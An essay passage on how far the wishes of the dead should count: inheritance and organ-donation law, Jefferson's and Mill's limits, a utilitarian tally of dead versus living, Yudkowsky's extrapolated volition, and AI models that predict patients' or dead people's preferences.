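The law often gives people less control over their bodies after death than over their money. In England, a person's instructions about burial or cremation don't legally bind the executor. The leading case, *Williams v Williams* (1882), closely resembles Zed's. Henry Crookenden asked a friend, Eliza Williams, to have his body cremated, and directed his executors to repay her. They let his family bury him instead. Williams had the body dug up and cremated abroad, then sued for her expenses. She lost because the judge held that nobody can own a corpse or dispose of one by will. If Zed had lived in England, his sister could not have forced his executor to cremate him.

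Organ donation is more complicated because formal law and medical practice differ. Dees describes Antonio, who has told his family all his life that he wants to be buried intact. When he dies, his wife Claire authorises doctors to take his organs, reasoning that he no longer has any interests and that the organs can save lives. Under England's Human Tissue Act 2004, Claire could not lawfully consent in his place because he had refused. The American Uniform Anatomical Gift Act generally requires a signed refusal, or one made to witnesses during a final illness, so Antonio's remarks might not bind her.

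Now suppose Antonio had wanted to donate and Claire objected. His recorded consent is legally sufficient in both countries, but British doctors rarely go ahead if the family firmly objects, so Claire could usually prevent the donation. Doctors defer to relatives partly because they rely on them for the patient's medical history and partly because they don't want to distress them or damage public trust. American organ-procurement organisations are generally more willing to proceed on the donor's consent alone.

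Since 2020, English law has also treated most adults as willing to donate their organs if they never recorded a decision. Relatives can prevent this by giving evidence that the person would not have wanted to donate, but at the bedside it can be hard to distinguish that evidence from the relatives' own objection.

The family's veto over organ donation doesn't fit the pattern we might expect, in which the living get their way more often when they have more at stake. It overrides both the donor's wish and the need of a patient waiting for a kidney, who has more to lose than anyone else involved. Relatives seem to prevail mainly because they are present when the decision is made.

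### Arguments for limiting the power of the dead

Thomas Jefferson gave the best-known argument for a strict limit in his 1789 *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, which claims that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they have a right to use it and take what it produces. He argued that when a man dies, his land goes back to society, and his heirs receive it only because society has made a law giving it to them. If people could bind their land after death, they could use up its produce for generations to come, and the land would then belong to the dead.

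Jefferson used mortality tables to calculate how long a generation's decisions can last. He imagined a society with 23,994 births a year, which would have 348,417 people aged over 21 at any time. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. After that, he thought, no debt, law or constitution could bind anyone as a matter of right. In his view, lenders in Genoa could not lend money to one generation of French people and collect interest from later generations for ever. He applied the same principle to land given in perpetuity to churches, hospitals and colleges.

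The 19-year limit is less principled than it looks. Someone who turns 21 a year after a law passes must live under it for another 18 years without having agreed to it, while almost half of those who did agree are still alive when it expires. According to the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, Madison replied that improvements made by the dead create a debt for the living who benefit from them. That is a good reason to pay for a bridge that one's grandparents built on credit, but not to obey their views about who may cross it.

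Jefferson argued that the power to repeal a law is no substitute for automatic expiry, because factions, corruption and unequal representation make it hard for the living to repeal laws they dislike. The Buck case supports him, since the people who wanted to change the restriction had to prove their case in court and failed after two and a half years.

John Stuart Mill proposed a more flexible limit in an 1833 essay on corporation and church property. He argued that the state should respect a founder's instructions during the founder's lifetime and for as long afterwards as a prudent person could foresee, and should then be free to put the endowment to better use. He wanted to keep endowments because he thought they could support valuable things that neither the market nor the government would pay for. Foresight is a more sensible standard than the death of half the adults, but it is hard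 to convert into years. The surprise in the Buck case came four years after Buck's death, long before Jefferson's 19 years or any likely version of Mill's period had passed.

Lam goes further and rejects posthumous property rights altogether. He argues that death already ends similar rights. The dead cannot vote, and a business owner cannot bind her company to manufacture in her home town forever after she dies. While alive, people can hand over political and business decisions on conditions, and they care about the future of both, so he sees no relevant difference between those rights and a right to leave money. He also imagines a world of "Maximal Scrooges", who all refuse to let anyone have their property after they die. In that world, if perpetual control were legitimate, the state would have to guard all the world's wealth on behalf of the dead.

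The comparison with business is weaker than Lam suggests, because owners can put their shares in a trust and give the trustees instructions, as Milton Hershey did with his chocolate company. The example of the Scrooges is a strong objection to perpetual control, but it does little to show that an ordinary will is unjust. If a woman leaves her house to a niece without conditions, a living person controls it.

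### Arguments for enforcement

The main argument from autonomy begins with gifts between living people. A woman who owns some money can give it away, attach a condition to the gift, or promise to give it later, and anyone who turns it down is no worse off than before. A bequest then seems to be just a conditional gift that arrives after the giver's death.

Lam replies that this assumes she still owns the money after she dies. If death ends ownership, she can't give away her house after she dies, just as she couldn't after selling it. This is a fair reply about wills, but she could also give the money to a charitable trust while she is alive, on the same conditions, and then die. Because she owned the money when she gave it, Lam's point about ownership doesn't show that her conditions should lapse, though his objection to perpetual control still might.

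The other argument is that letting donors control their gifts encourages them to give. Rob Atkinson, whom Eason (2010) quotes in *Motive, Duty, and the Management of Restricted Charitable Gifts*, describes a bargain in which donors get perpetual control and society gets, for public purposes, wealth that would otherwise have gone to private individuals. *Beyond Donor Intent* calls this a "quid pro quo", but notes that restrictions can become more and more inefficient as society changes. The incentive argument is the assurance argument for keeping faith with the dead, applied to money, and it fails if donors would give just as much without the control.

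Dale found many claims that wider cy-près powers would deter donors, but knew of no data on whether they would. He noticed that in late 1986, a few months after the Buck ruling, community foundations ran a newspaper advertisement assuring donors that their gifts would always carry out their original purposes. It didn't mention variance powers. The foundations evidently thought permanence would appeal to donors, but the advertisement doesn't show how much donors would give without it.

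Suppose that letting courts redirect gifts more freely made each dollar do 20 per cent more good, but put off some donors, so that total giving fell by a fraction $d$. The change would still be worthwhile if $1.2(1-d) > 1$, that is, if giving fell by less than a sixth. If the gain per dollar were smaller, a smaller fall in giving would cancel it out.

### Features that recur

Four features recur in these rules, although no legal system applies them everywhere. First, many places limit how long private trusts can last, but usually not charitable ones. Second, a living representative, such as an executor or attorney general, has to act for the dead person. Third, courts can revise some instructions when circumstances change. Fourth, some living claimants, especially creditors and close family, take priority over the dead person's wishes.

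The recurrence is only moderate evidence that these features are wise. England, Ireland and the American states inherited much of their law from the same source, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The French and German reserved shares are better evidence for giving some family claims priority, because those countries reached a similar result by a different route.

The features can also work against each other. Revision depends on a representative who will ask for it honestly, and the Buck Trust's representative had a conflict of interest. The San Francisco Foundation was supposed to carry out Buck's wishes, but it also served the four counties that would have gained if the court had set those wishes aside.

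## What follows if the wishes of all past generations are added up?

The traditional rule against perpetuities ends most private arrangements within about a century, so courts seldom have to consider what people wanted a thousand years ago. A preference-utilitarian sum has no such cut-off. If the father's wish about his house counts after his death, so do the wishes about the present that a great many medieval farmers, Roman soldiers and other people still held when they died.

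### How many dead there are for each living person

Population records cover only a tiny part of human history, so demographers have to estimate how many people have been born. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* starts with two people in 190,000 BCE. It sets a population for each of a dozen later dates, assumes steady growth in between, and applies a birth rate to each period. The result is about 117 billion births by 2022.

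Roughly half a billion more people have been born since then, based on the 132 million births that *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) gives for 2025. About 8.3 billion people are now alive, according to UN estimates in Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag* (July 2026). That leaves about 109.2 billion dead, or 13.2 for each living person.

Suppose that the dead all wanted one thing and the living all want the opposite. If every wish counts equally for its strength, the dead prevail when their number $D$ times their average strength $s_D$ exceeds the same product for the living, that is, when

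$$\frac{s_D}{s_L} > \frac{L}{D} = \frac{8.3}{109.2} \approx 0.076.$$

The wishes of the dead can therefore outweigh those of the living even if they are, on average, only about a thirteenth as strong. For example, if the living want archaeologists to open ancient tombs, and the average strength of that wish is 10, the opposing wishes of the dead would outweigh it with an average strength of 0.8.

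PRB's figures imply that this majority used to be much larger. There were about 188 dead people for each living person in 1650 and 42 in 1950, and there are projected to be about 11 in 2050. Under equal weighting, a generation in 1650 that unanimously wanted to change an old custom would have been outweighed by predecessors who each cared a hundredth as much about keeping it.

The number of people who have ever lived is very uncertain. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* treats 117 billion as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and gets 93 billion or more than 140 billion from older data, depending on the method. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) estimates only 66 billion, with a likely range of 55 to 82 billion. Most of the gap comes from PRB's assumption that life expectancy at birth was only about ten years for most of human history. The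 blogger found almost no documented population whose life expectancy stayed below twenty. The post is unsigned, but this criticism seems reasonable, and accepting it would reduce the ratio of dead to living to about 7 to 1.

Many of the dead also never had a wish about what would happen after they died. Conversable Economist's *Mortality rate of children over the last two millennia* (2019) gives averages from many studies for the two thousand years up to about 1900, when 26.9 per cent of children died before their first birthday and 46.2 per cent before they were fifteen. If we apply the second figure to all of PRB's dead, 58.8 billion remain. For a fair comparison we should leave out living children too. If they make up a quarter of the living, the ratio is 9.4 to 1. (This correction overlaps with the blogger's, because a lower life expectancy mostly means more dead infants.)

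Neither correction changes the basic result. Applying both still leaves a ratio of roughly 5 dead to 1 living, so the dead would win any vote in which they were united and cared more than a fifth as much as the living.

### Giving older generations less weight

An obvious response is to let a wish count for less as time passes. Suppose that its weight halves every 50 years after the person's death, and that $d$ people have died each year. The weighted number of dead is then

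$$\int_0^\infty d \cdot 2^{-t/50}\,dt = \frac{50\,d}{\ln 2} \approx 72\,d.$$

With $d$ at 50 million, this comes to 3.6 billion, less than half the number of living people. The assumption is reasonable, since the UN figures in StatisticsTimes' *World death and birth rate* (2024) range from 46 million deaths in 1962 to 70 million in 2021. The total is almost the same if we use the actual figures since 1950 and calculate earlier deaths from PRB's births and populations.

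| Weighting | Weighted dead (billions) | Weighted dead per living person | Strength an average dead person's wish needs, if a living person's is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, PRB's total | 109.2 | 13.2 | 0.08 |
| Equal, PRB's total, without the under-15s | 58.8 | 9.4 | 0.11 |
| Equal, Random Lives' total | 57.7 | 7.0 | 0.14 |
| Halving every 100 years | 7.2 | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| Halving every 50 years | 3.6 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
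| Halving every 25 years | 1.8 | 0.22 | 4.6 |

A designer's choice of discount matters far more than the demographic uncertainty, and it largely determines whether the wishes of the living or the dead prevail. Going from PRB's total to the blogger's roughly halves the influence of the dead, while introducing a 50-year half-life divides it by thirty.

It is hard to justify any particular half-life on principle. Feinberg thought that surviving interests fade as the people who knew the dead person die, which might suggest a half-life of about 50 years. But he was thinking mainly of reputations, and a wish about a forest may not fade at the same speed. The discount also has odd effects. The father's wish about his house needed a weight of at least 0.875 to prevail over his children's. With a 50-year half-life, its weight falls below that a little under ten years after his death. The discount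 therefore implies that the children should keep the house for nine years and sell it in the tenth, although nothing about the house or the family has changed.

Someone could defend the discount as a rule of thumb because older wishes are more likely to be obsolete or obscure. This is sensible if a system cannot examine wishes one by one. But Alfred Nobel died 130 years ago, so a 50-year half-life gives his wish about the prizes only a sixth of its original weight, even though his instructions are well documented and the prizes still exist. A system that can check whether a wish is obsolete should do that instead of discounting it for age, since doing both would count the same defect twice.

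### Wishes that cancel out or no longer apply

The dead agreed on little. Suppose that everyone, living or dead, cares equally about some question, that the living all take one side, and that the dead split 60 to 40 against them. Most of the dead cancel each other out, leaving a net 21.8 billion against the living. The dead still prevail, but each dead person's preference must now be at least 38 per cent as strong as a living person's, compared with 8 per cent if the dead were unanimous. At equal strength, the living win if fewer than about 54 per cent of the dead oppose them.

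Most of the dead also had no view on most of today's questions. Nobody who died before 1800 had any wishes about nuclear waste, for example. If one dead person in twenty had a relevant wish, and they all agreed, each of their wishes would still need to be about one and a half times as strong as a living person's to equal the wishes of the living in total. The ratio of 13 to 1 therefore matters mainly for questions people have faced in every age, such as what to do with bodies and graves, whom to worship, and how children should treat their parents' wishes.

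Rønnow-Rasmussen observes that most of the preferences the dead did have were not about the present or future. A woman in 1340 who wanted rain for her barley wanted it that summer. Other wishes were about the future, but what they concerned is gone. A king wanted his line to keep the throne of a kingdom that no longer exists. A priest wanted a lamp kept burning in a temple that is now under a reservoir. Nothing anyone does today can satisfy these wishes, so they can't affect a choice between two acts.

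It is less clear whether to count a wish that has already failed but could fail again. Suppose a man wished to lie undisturbed in his grave, and railway builders dug it up in 1860. His wish counts against a second excavation only if the same wish can fail more than once.

### Rosa's posthumous slights

Kultgen (2022) argues in *Posthumous Repugnancy* that many small harms after death could outweigh an excellent life, and his argument relies on repeated failures of this kind. His main example is Rosa, who dies contented at a hundred, having achieved all her goals. Her only desire about what would happen after her death, and not a very strong one, was that anyone who spoke of her would say only positive things. Nearly everyone forgets her except some neighbours, who believe she was the Antichrist. They found a cult whose members speak ill of her every day, and it survives for perhaps thousands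 of years.

If Rosa's life was worth 10,000 to her when she died, and each day's observance harms her by 0.01, her life will not have been worth living once the cult has lasted more than a million days, or about 2,740 years.

Dating the harm to Rosa's lifetime, as Pitcher would, doesn't avoid this conclusion. Her life would then stop being worth living when she forms the desire, even though everything is going well at the time. Hardly anyone would accept a further implication Kultgen draws, that if these harms were real, it could be reasonable for Rosa to end her life at thirty to prevent them, giving up seventy excellent years.

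Kultgen answers the reply that only the cult's first insult counts by imagining two men, Michael and Dwight, who want equally strongly for their partners to be faithful. Over five years, Michael's partner kisses someone else once, and Dwight's partner is unfaithful fifty times. Neither man finds out or feels any effect. If unfelt harm exists, Dwight seems to have suffered more of it. A defender could say that Dwight's desire was frustrated to a greater degree, or that he had many similar desires, but Kultgen thinks the same would then be true of Rosa.

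The defender can accept that a wish can be frustrated by degrees and still cap the total. Perhaps one kiss frustrates a tenth of what Michael wanted, while fifty infidelities frustrate nearly all of what Dwight wanted, and no number of infidelities could frustrate more than all of it. Kultgen objects that two identical insults would then do different amounts of harm just because one came later. He describes a travelling salesman whom an old enemy secretly slanders in every new town for thirty years, and sees no reason why the later slanders should matter less than the first.

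I think the cap survives this objection. A desire is weak if Rosa would give up very little to have it satisfied. Suppose she would have given up at most 5 units of her life's value to guarantee that nobody ever spoke ill of her. It would be strange for the complete failure of that desire to make her life 10,000 units worse. If its failure could outweigh everything else in her life, the desire was extremely strong, and the result is less surprising. The salesman is different because he makes new friends in each town and presumably wants each group to think well of him, so he has many desires that can fail one after another.

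Kultgen also considers the view that no amount of posthumous harm could outweigh any harm during life. He rightly rejects it, because it would make posthumous harm trivial. An executor could then ignore a will to avoid the inconvenience of signing some papers.

Whether the harm of neglecting a dead person's wish is capped makes a large difference to the sum over all past generations. Billions of people probably wanted their descendants to remember them or tend their graves. If every day of neglect harms the dead again, an AI could always prevent further harm by starting to honour their wishes, and the case for doing so would never weaken. If the harm has a limit, most of these wishes nearly reached it many centuries ago, and honouring them now would prevent little harm.

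### Mistaken wishes

Some of the wishes that remain rest on false beliefs. Suppose a man wanted offerings at his tomb because he thought he would go hungry without them. He is not hungry, so the offerings would not give him what he was after. Harsanyi's preference utilitarianism handles such cases by counting what people would want if they were better informed. His *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* discusses this distinction between actual and informed preferences at length. According to Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, his theory also sets aside choices people make in poor conditions for choosing, such as rashness or strong excitement.

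Correcting people's beliefs doesn't always remove a wish. The same man might also have wanted the offerings as a sign of his family's respect, and that part of the wish would remain. Or, with his beliefs corrected, he might have wanted something else, such as a stone with his name on it. Idealising the wishes of the dead can therefore add claims as well as remove them.

Heath asks in a subtitle whether a theory of justice that puts personal freedom at risk can be just. This worry is especially strong for the dead because, unlike the living, they cannot protest when someone announces what they would want if they knew better. Their heirs also have an interest in concluding that the dead, if better informed, would agree with them.

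### Wishes to persecute or exclude

Many people in the past wanted others to suffer or be excluded because of their religion, race or way of life. Better information would remove some of these wishes. Someone who wanted witches burned because he thought they caused disease would presumably have stopped wanting this if he had understood what does. But others hated their neighbours, and a preference utilitarian has to decide whether to count their wishes.

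If the wishes of the dead and the living are weighted equally, a faint dislike spread over many generations can outweigh what matters most to people living now. For example, if 100,000 members of a religious minority want to go on living in a city, each with strength 1,000, their wishes total 100 million. If ten billion dead people, less than a tenth of all the dead, wanted people of other faiths kept out of such places, each with strength 0.02, their wishes total 200 million.

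*Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982) includes essays by Harsanyi and Hare, who disagreed about whether antisocial preferences should count. Harsanyi would exclude all clearly antisocial preferences, including sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. In his view, someone who feels malice is still a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality has no claim to be considered. He returned to the subject in *Problems with act-utilitarianism and with malevolent preferences* (1988), his contribution to a book of essays on Hare.

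Hare held that impartiality means giving equal weight to equally strong preferences, whoever has them and whatever they are for. To exclude some as evil, we would have to make a moral judgement before doing the calculation that is supposed to justify our moral judgements. He thought that cruel preferences would almost always be outweighed in realistic cases, because victims have so much at stake, and that utilitarians have excellent reasons to bring people up to detest cruelty.

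Hare's point about circularity is a good one, but his reassurance about realistic cases depends on how many people count. A sadist's pleasure seldom outweighs his victim's pain, and even the pleasure of a few hundred sadists seldom does. But the combined ill will of ten billion people may well outweigh it. Hare largely avoids this problem because his account of prudence leaves out preferences about times when a person will no longer have them. A utilitarian who includes the dead can't rely on the victim's pain outweighing the malice, as Hare does.

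The case for a filter is also stronger for the dead because a dead bigot feels nothing, so ignoring his wish makes nobody's experience worse. Frustrating a living bigot causes him some distress, which a utilitarian has to count even if she ignores the preference itself.

Deciding which wishes to filter out is harder than deciding to filter. A wish that comes from hatred of a minority is easy to exclude, but a grandmother who wanted her grandchildren to marry within their faith may have cared about keeping a small community alive. Harsanyi's reference to *part* of a personality suggests that we should divide wishes where we can. The donor of the park in Macon wanted the city to have a park and wanted black people kept out of it. A filter could keep the first wish and remove the second.

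The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposes a broader exclusion: social evaluation should ignore people's concern for the welfare of others, whether altruistic or malicious, when that concern does not affect their own welfare. Because this rule treats kindness and malice alike, it avoids the charge of excluding only the wishes we dislike. But it would also exclude the wish of the father who wanted his daughter to recover from her illness. Her recovery would still count for her own sake, so she might lose little, but the dead would lose nearly all their influence over how living people fare.

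### Whom Yudkowsky would include

Correcting mistaken wishes and dealing with malicious ones are also central to a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* sets out his idea for what to do with an extremely advanced AI system, if its builders were confident that they could give it a complicated goal. The AI would do roughly what currently existing humans would want it to do if they:

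- knew everything it knew
- could think as fast as it could and consider all the arguments
- knew themselves perfectly and had more self-control.

The AI would act on people's idealised wishes only to the extent that most of those wishes agree. Perhaps nearly everyone would want the AI not to kill them, but people would differ over pizza toppings, so it should not act on those preferences. Agreement need not mean a simple majority, because a few people with strong wishes can outweigh many who hardly care.

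In a simple case of extrapolation, a friend asks for orange juice from the fridge. There is none, but there is lemonade, and she would ask for that if she knew. Yudkowsky extends this idea to moral arguments. Someone who wants revenge on another family might stop wanting it after a long talk about what revenge does to societies.

Part of the motivation is to avoid lock-in, in which one generation's values bind everyone who comes later. On Arbital's account, if the ancient Greeks had invented superintelligence, their own values would have led them to ask it for glorious deaths in battle. They would have done better to specify a procedure for working out what they would want if they knew more and had heard better arguments. Present-day people may be just as mistaken, so they should do the same.

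Arbital also asks why the procedure should not include "all deceased human beings". It accepts that two of the reasons for excluding other groups apply poorly to the dead. Some dead people contributed to the project, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, an early writer on machines more intelligent than humans. The idealised wishes of the dead are also less likely to be alien to ours than those of other mammals or of intelligent life elsewhere. The main reason for excluding the dead is political: "the people who are still alive" is a simple group to agree on, and it contains everyone who takes part in current politics. The AI could still include the physicist Leo Szilard if most living people's idealised wishes favoured it, and if they did not, he would be unable to object.

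This is a reason to expect the living to leave out the dead, but a poor reason to think it fair. Babies can't rebuke anyone either, yet Arbital includes them, along with people in uncontacted tribes and any cryonics patients (people frozen at death in the hope of later revival) who could be revived. It argues that ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring powerless dead ones, that the people it includes will be present in the future the AI shapes, and that their relatives might object. The second point is the most convincing, and it explains why revivable patients belong with the living. The third also applies to many of the dead.

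A commenter on the page doubts that living people are such an obvious group to choose. He imagines several people arguing over whom to include. One of them, "old-fashioned" Dennis, wants to give equal weight to every human who has ever lived. No option seems to the commenter natural enough to rule out the others.

The dead can still influence the result through the living, and this could include even a man whom everyone has forgotten. If the living knew everything the AI knew, they would know as much about him as it did, and they might decide that his wish deserves respect. How much this protects him depends on whether well-informed people would care about the dead, which nobody knows.

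Arbital also proposes a safeguard against malicious wishes. The idealised wishes of the project's contributors could serve as a veto on the result for humanity as a whole. After a veto, the AI would start again without the parts of people's wills that would act with no concern for others if given unchecked power. Like Harsanyi's exclusion, this can remove part of a person's will while leaving the rest, but it applies only after idealisation and only if the first result is intolerable.

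If everyone who has ever lived were consulted, as Dennis wants, the living would make up about 7 per cent of the total and could not form a majority even if they all agreed. This would matter little if everyone's wishes converged under idealisation, because an ancient Greek who had learned everything and heard every argument would want much the same as we would. There would then also be little need to consult him. If wishes did not converge, the dead could outvote the living about the world the living inhabit, but excluding the dead would leave most of the people who have ever lived without a say.

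## Can an AI find out what a dead person wanted, or speak for them?

Anyone who gives weight to the wishes of the dead must first find out what those wishes were. Most dead people left no record of them. Where a record exists, an AI could use it to answer several questions.

### What she said, would have said, or would want

Suppose Irene, a poet who died in 2005, left a note telling her executor to let anyone read her letters. A publisher now wants to train a chatbot on them to answer readers' questions in her style.

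The executor can ask what Irene said, and she wrote clearly in the note that anyone may read the letters. He can also ask what she would have said about the chatbot, which she never imagined. She often complained about poets who imitated her, so he might guess that she would have refused. Or he can ask what she would have wanted if she had been better informed. Irene wrongly believed that nothing in the letters could hurt her brother. If she had known that they could, she might have wanted nobody to read them.

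Courts use a standard called substituted judgement to work out what someone would have said. *Clarifying substituted judgement* (Phillips and Wendler, 2014) traces it to English property cases of the early nineteenth century. Before then, judges could spend the money of a person who had lost mental capacity only for that person's own benefit, even when the person would clearly have wanted to help a relative in need. The new standard let judges consider how the person would have wanted to use the money. American courts later applied it to medical treatment, where it usually means making the decision the patient would have made if competent.

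According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, the orthodox view is that doctors should follow a written directive if there is one and otherwise use substituted judgement. If they know too little about the patient's values to do that, they should do what is best for the patient. This last standard is little help with the dead, because what is best for a patient usually means things like comfort and recovery.

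Phillips and Wendler think that people often apply substituted judgement too literally. If a patient often misunderstood risks, the person deciding for him shouldn't copy the misunderstanding. If he always avoided injections, that person should ask why before refusing antibiotics on his behalf. Phillips and Wendler would choose whatever best promotes the life the patient valued. Their approach corrects some of his mistakes, but only by his own standards. A system that tried to work out what Irene would want after hearing every argument, as in Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, would have much more room to replace her values with someone else's.

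It also matters whether anyone can check the answer. Irene's note is good evidence of what she said. Researchers can test a method for predicting what people would say about new cases by comparing its predictions with living people's answers. But nobody can test a prediction of what people would want if fully informed, even with living people, because nobody can fully inform them.

### What makes the dead hard to learn from

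Systems that learn people's preferences rely heavily on correction. If an assistant books a flight that is too early, the traveller complains and the assistant can adjust. Irene can't answer questions or complain about a wrong guess. Her relatives could correct the system instead, but it would then learn which answers they accept.

Old records can also be out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review which found that most patients' wishes about end-of-life care were stable, but about 30 per cent of patients changed theirs unpredictably. If Irene wrote at thirty that she wanted to be buried beside her parents, the system can't ask her whether she still wanted this at sixty. On Asker's view, whether ignoring the wish harms her could depend on whether she had abandoned it.

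The dead also left very unequal amounts of evidence about what they wanted. A blogger may leave millions of words, while a farm labourer who died in 1850 may have left only his name in a parish register. If a system gives more weight to wishes it is confident about, the blogger gains influence by having written more. If it infers the labourer's wishes from his contemporaries' writings, it credits him with the opinions of people who wrote, which he may not have shared.

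### How well relatives predict

Patients who have lost the capacity to make decisions are the best-measured comparison to the dead, because they also can't say what they want and someone else has to decide. They raise similar philosophical questions. In *Surviving Interests and Living Wills*, Davis imagines a Jehovah's Witness with a disease that leaves her asleep, apparently forever. It still seems wrong to give her the blood transfusion she had always refused, which fits Asker's distinction between losing a desire and abandoning it.

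Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient whether a relative has predicted his wishes correctly, so they study people who are still competent. They ask each person whether he would want a particular treatment in a given situation, such as a coma after a stroke, and separately ask a relative to predict his answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) combined 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of people and 19,526 pairs of answers. The relatives and other chosen representatives were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for tossing a coin if the only answers were yes and no.

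Surrogates were no better at predicting patients' wishes when the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, cites evidence that such discussions only make people less likely to say they don't know. Part of the problem may be that people assume others are like them. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) asked 153 people in relationships about hypothetical end-of-life decisions. The participants predicted that their partners would decide much as they would themselves.

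The 68 per cent figure may not apply to wishes about what happens after death. More than 90 per cent of the scenarios were about life-sustaining treatment, and Zed's sister may know much better whether he wanted cremation than whether he would have accepted a ventilator. But an error rate this large could still change a decision. If there were only a 68 per cent chance that the father wanted his house kept, and a 32 per cent chance that he didn't care, the expected strength of his wish would fall from 8 to about 5.4. His children's wish, with a strength of 7, would then outweigh his even if the wishes of the dead count as much as those of the living.

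### Predicting from other people's answers

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, compared relatives with a simple rule based on American opinion surveys. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and that otherwise they don't. It was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, and relatives were right in 78.4 per cent of the same cases. (Both figures are higher than 68 per cent, probably because these scenarios were easier.)

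The rule did as well as people who had known the patient for years, although it used no information about the patient. This shows how poorly relatives predict more than how good the rule is. In one survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75 per cent of 1,311 adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A system that assumes this about everyone will be right about three people in four, but it will be wrong about everyone who disagrees. People with unusual wishes have the most to lose from this kind of prediction, and they may most need someone to find out what they wanted.

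More detailed predictors use facts about the individual. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added more about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, but even the best, at 70.6 per cent accuracy, was wrong nearly three times in ten. *Patient preference predictors revisited* notes that no hospital had adopted a preference predictor 18 years after researchers first proposed one.

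### Predicting from a person's own words

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed training an existing language model on a particular patient's emails, blog posts, answers to medical questionnaires and other writing, along with records of past choices. Ideally the patient would have given permission, but otherwise a relative or other representative could give it. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how strongly, and how much say the family should have.

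Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply to critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They say they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. They also concede that no method can be fully validated on real patients. Even if a patient recovers and says what she would have wanted, the illness may have changed her mind. They think the best available approach is to compare methods on competent people, as researchers already do with relatives.

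Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a model trained on a patient's writings to predict their wishes is either unnecessary or unhelpful. If the writings contain relevant statements, the family and doctors would do better to read them. If they don't, the model relies on patterns in its general training data and presents a guess about most people in the patient's style. Training the model on the writings also discards context, such as whether a remark was a joke, when the patient made it and to whom.

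Marchegiani would instead have an AI search the writings and quote the relevant passages, with their dates and sources. For Irene, it would retrieve the note and her complaints about imitators, and leave the executor to decide what they imply about the chatbot.

The dilemma is slightly oversimplified. Hundreds of letters might together show that Irene hated publicity, even if each is weak evidence alone, and a model could detect a pattern that a reader would miss. But the search tool could also show the executor many of those letters, and he could see how weak each one is. A more serious limitation is that he may read the evidence unfairly because he wants the publisher's money.

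### Language models of named individuals

Recent studies have tested how well language models can answer questions as a particular living person would. In the best-known one, Park and colleagues interviewed about a thousand Americans and gave each transcript to a model. The participants also answered the test questions twice, two weeks apart, because people don't always give the same answer twice. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), Park and colleagues divided the model's accuracy by each person's consistency, so a score of 1 means the model predicts people's answers as well as their own earlier answers do. On a general social survey, the models scored 0.83 with the interview alone, 0.86 with survey answers added, and 0.74 with only demographic facts. On economic games, where people make choices about money, they scored 0.66.

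Another project, Twin-2K-500, collected much more structured information. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) says that 2,058 people each answered 500 questions, and the researchers kept 88 of the questions back for testing. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the basic models were 71.7 per cent accurate, or about 88 per cent of people's consistency with their own answers, but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested.

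These scores can make the models seem to capture more about individuals than they do. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared models given rich data about each person with models given only demographic facts. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the first group scored 0.748 and the second 0.746, a difference that could easily be chance. Random answers scored 0.629. Park and colleagues found a larger benefit from personal information, perhaps because a long interview reveals things that survey answers don't. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the form of the information and on the questions asked.

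*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) comes closer to the situation of the dead, because it includes predicting people's answers to personality questionnaires from text they had written. Most models' predictions stayed close to the population average or to the model's own defaults, even where their average error was low. GPT-4 was a partial exception, and newer models may do better.

None of this shows how accurate a model of Irene would be. The participants in the interview and survey studies were alive and gave researchers information for the purpose, while Irene left only the records that happened to survive. They also answered the test questions at around the time they gave that information, not decades later in a world with new technology. Researchers could check every prediction against the participant's own answer, which they can't do for Irene.

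### Models of past periods

For people who left no record of their wishes, an AI could try to infer them from what others wrote at the time. Several teams have trained language models only on old texts so that the models don't pick up modern ideas. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on no texts from after 1913. When its developers tested such models on 2,344 historical events, the models were worse at predicting descriptions of events after their cut-off, as expected. This is good evidence that the cut-off works, but not that the models can infer what ordinary people wanted.

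*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether models can write as people did in the past. Its 866 questions come from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930, and models have to answer as, for example, an American fashion writer of the 1870s. On the questions that required writing a passage, GPT-5.6 scored highest, with 71.7 on a scale where genuine period answers average 90. Talkie, a model trained only on texts from before 1930, scored 32.9.

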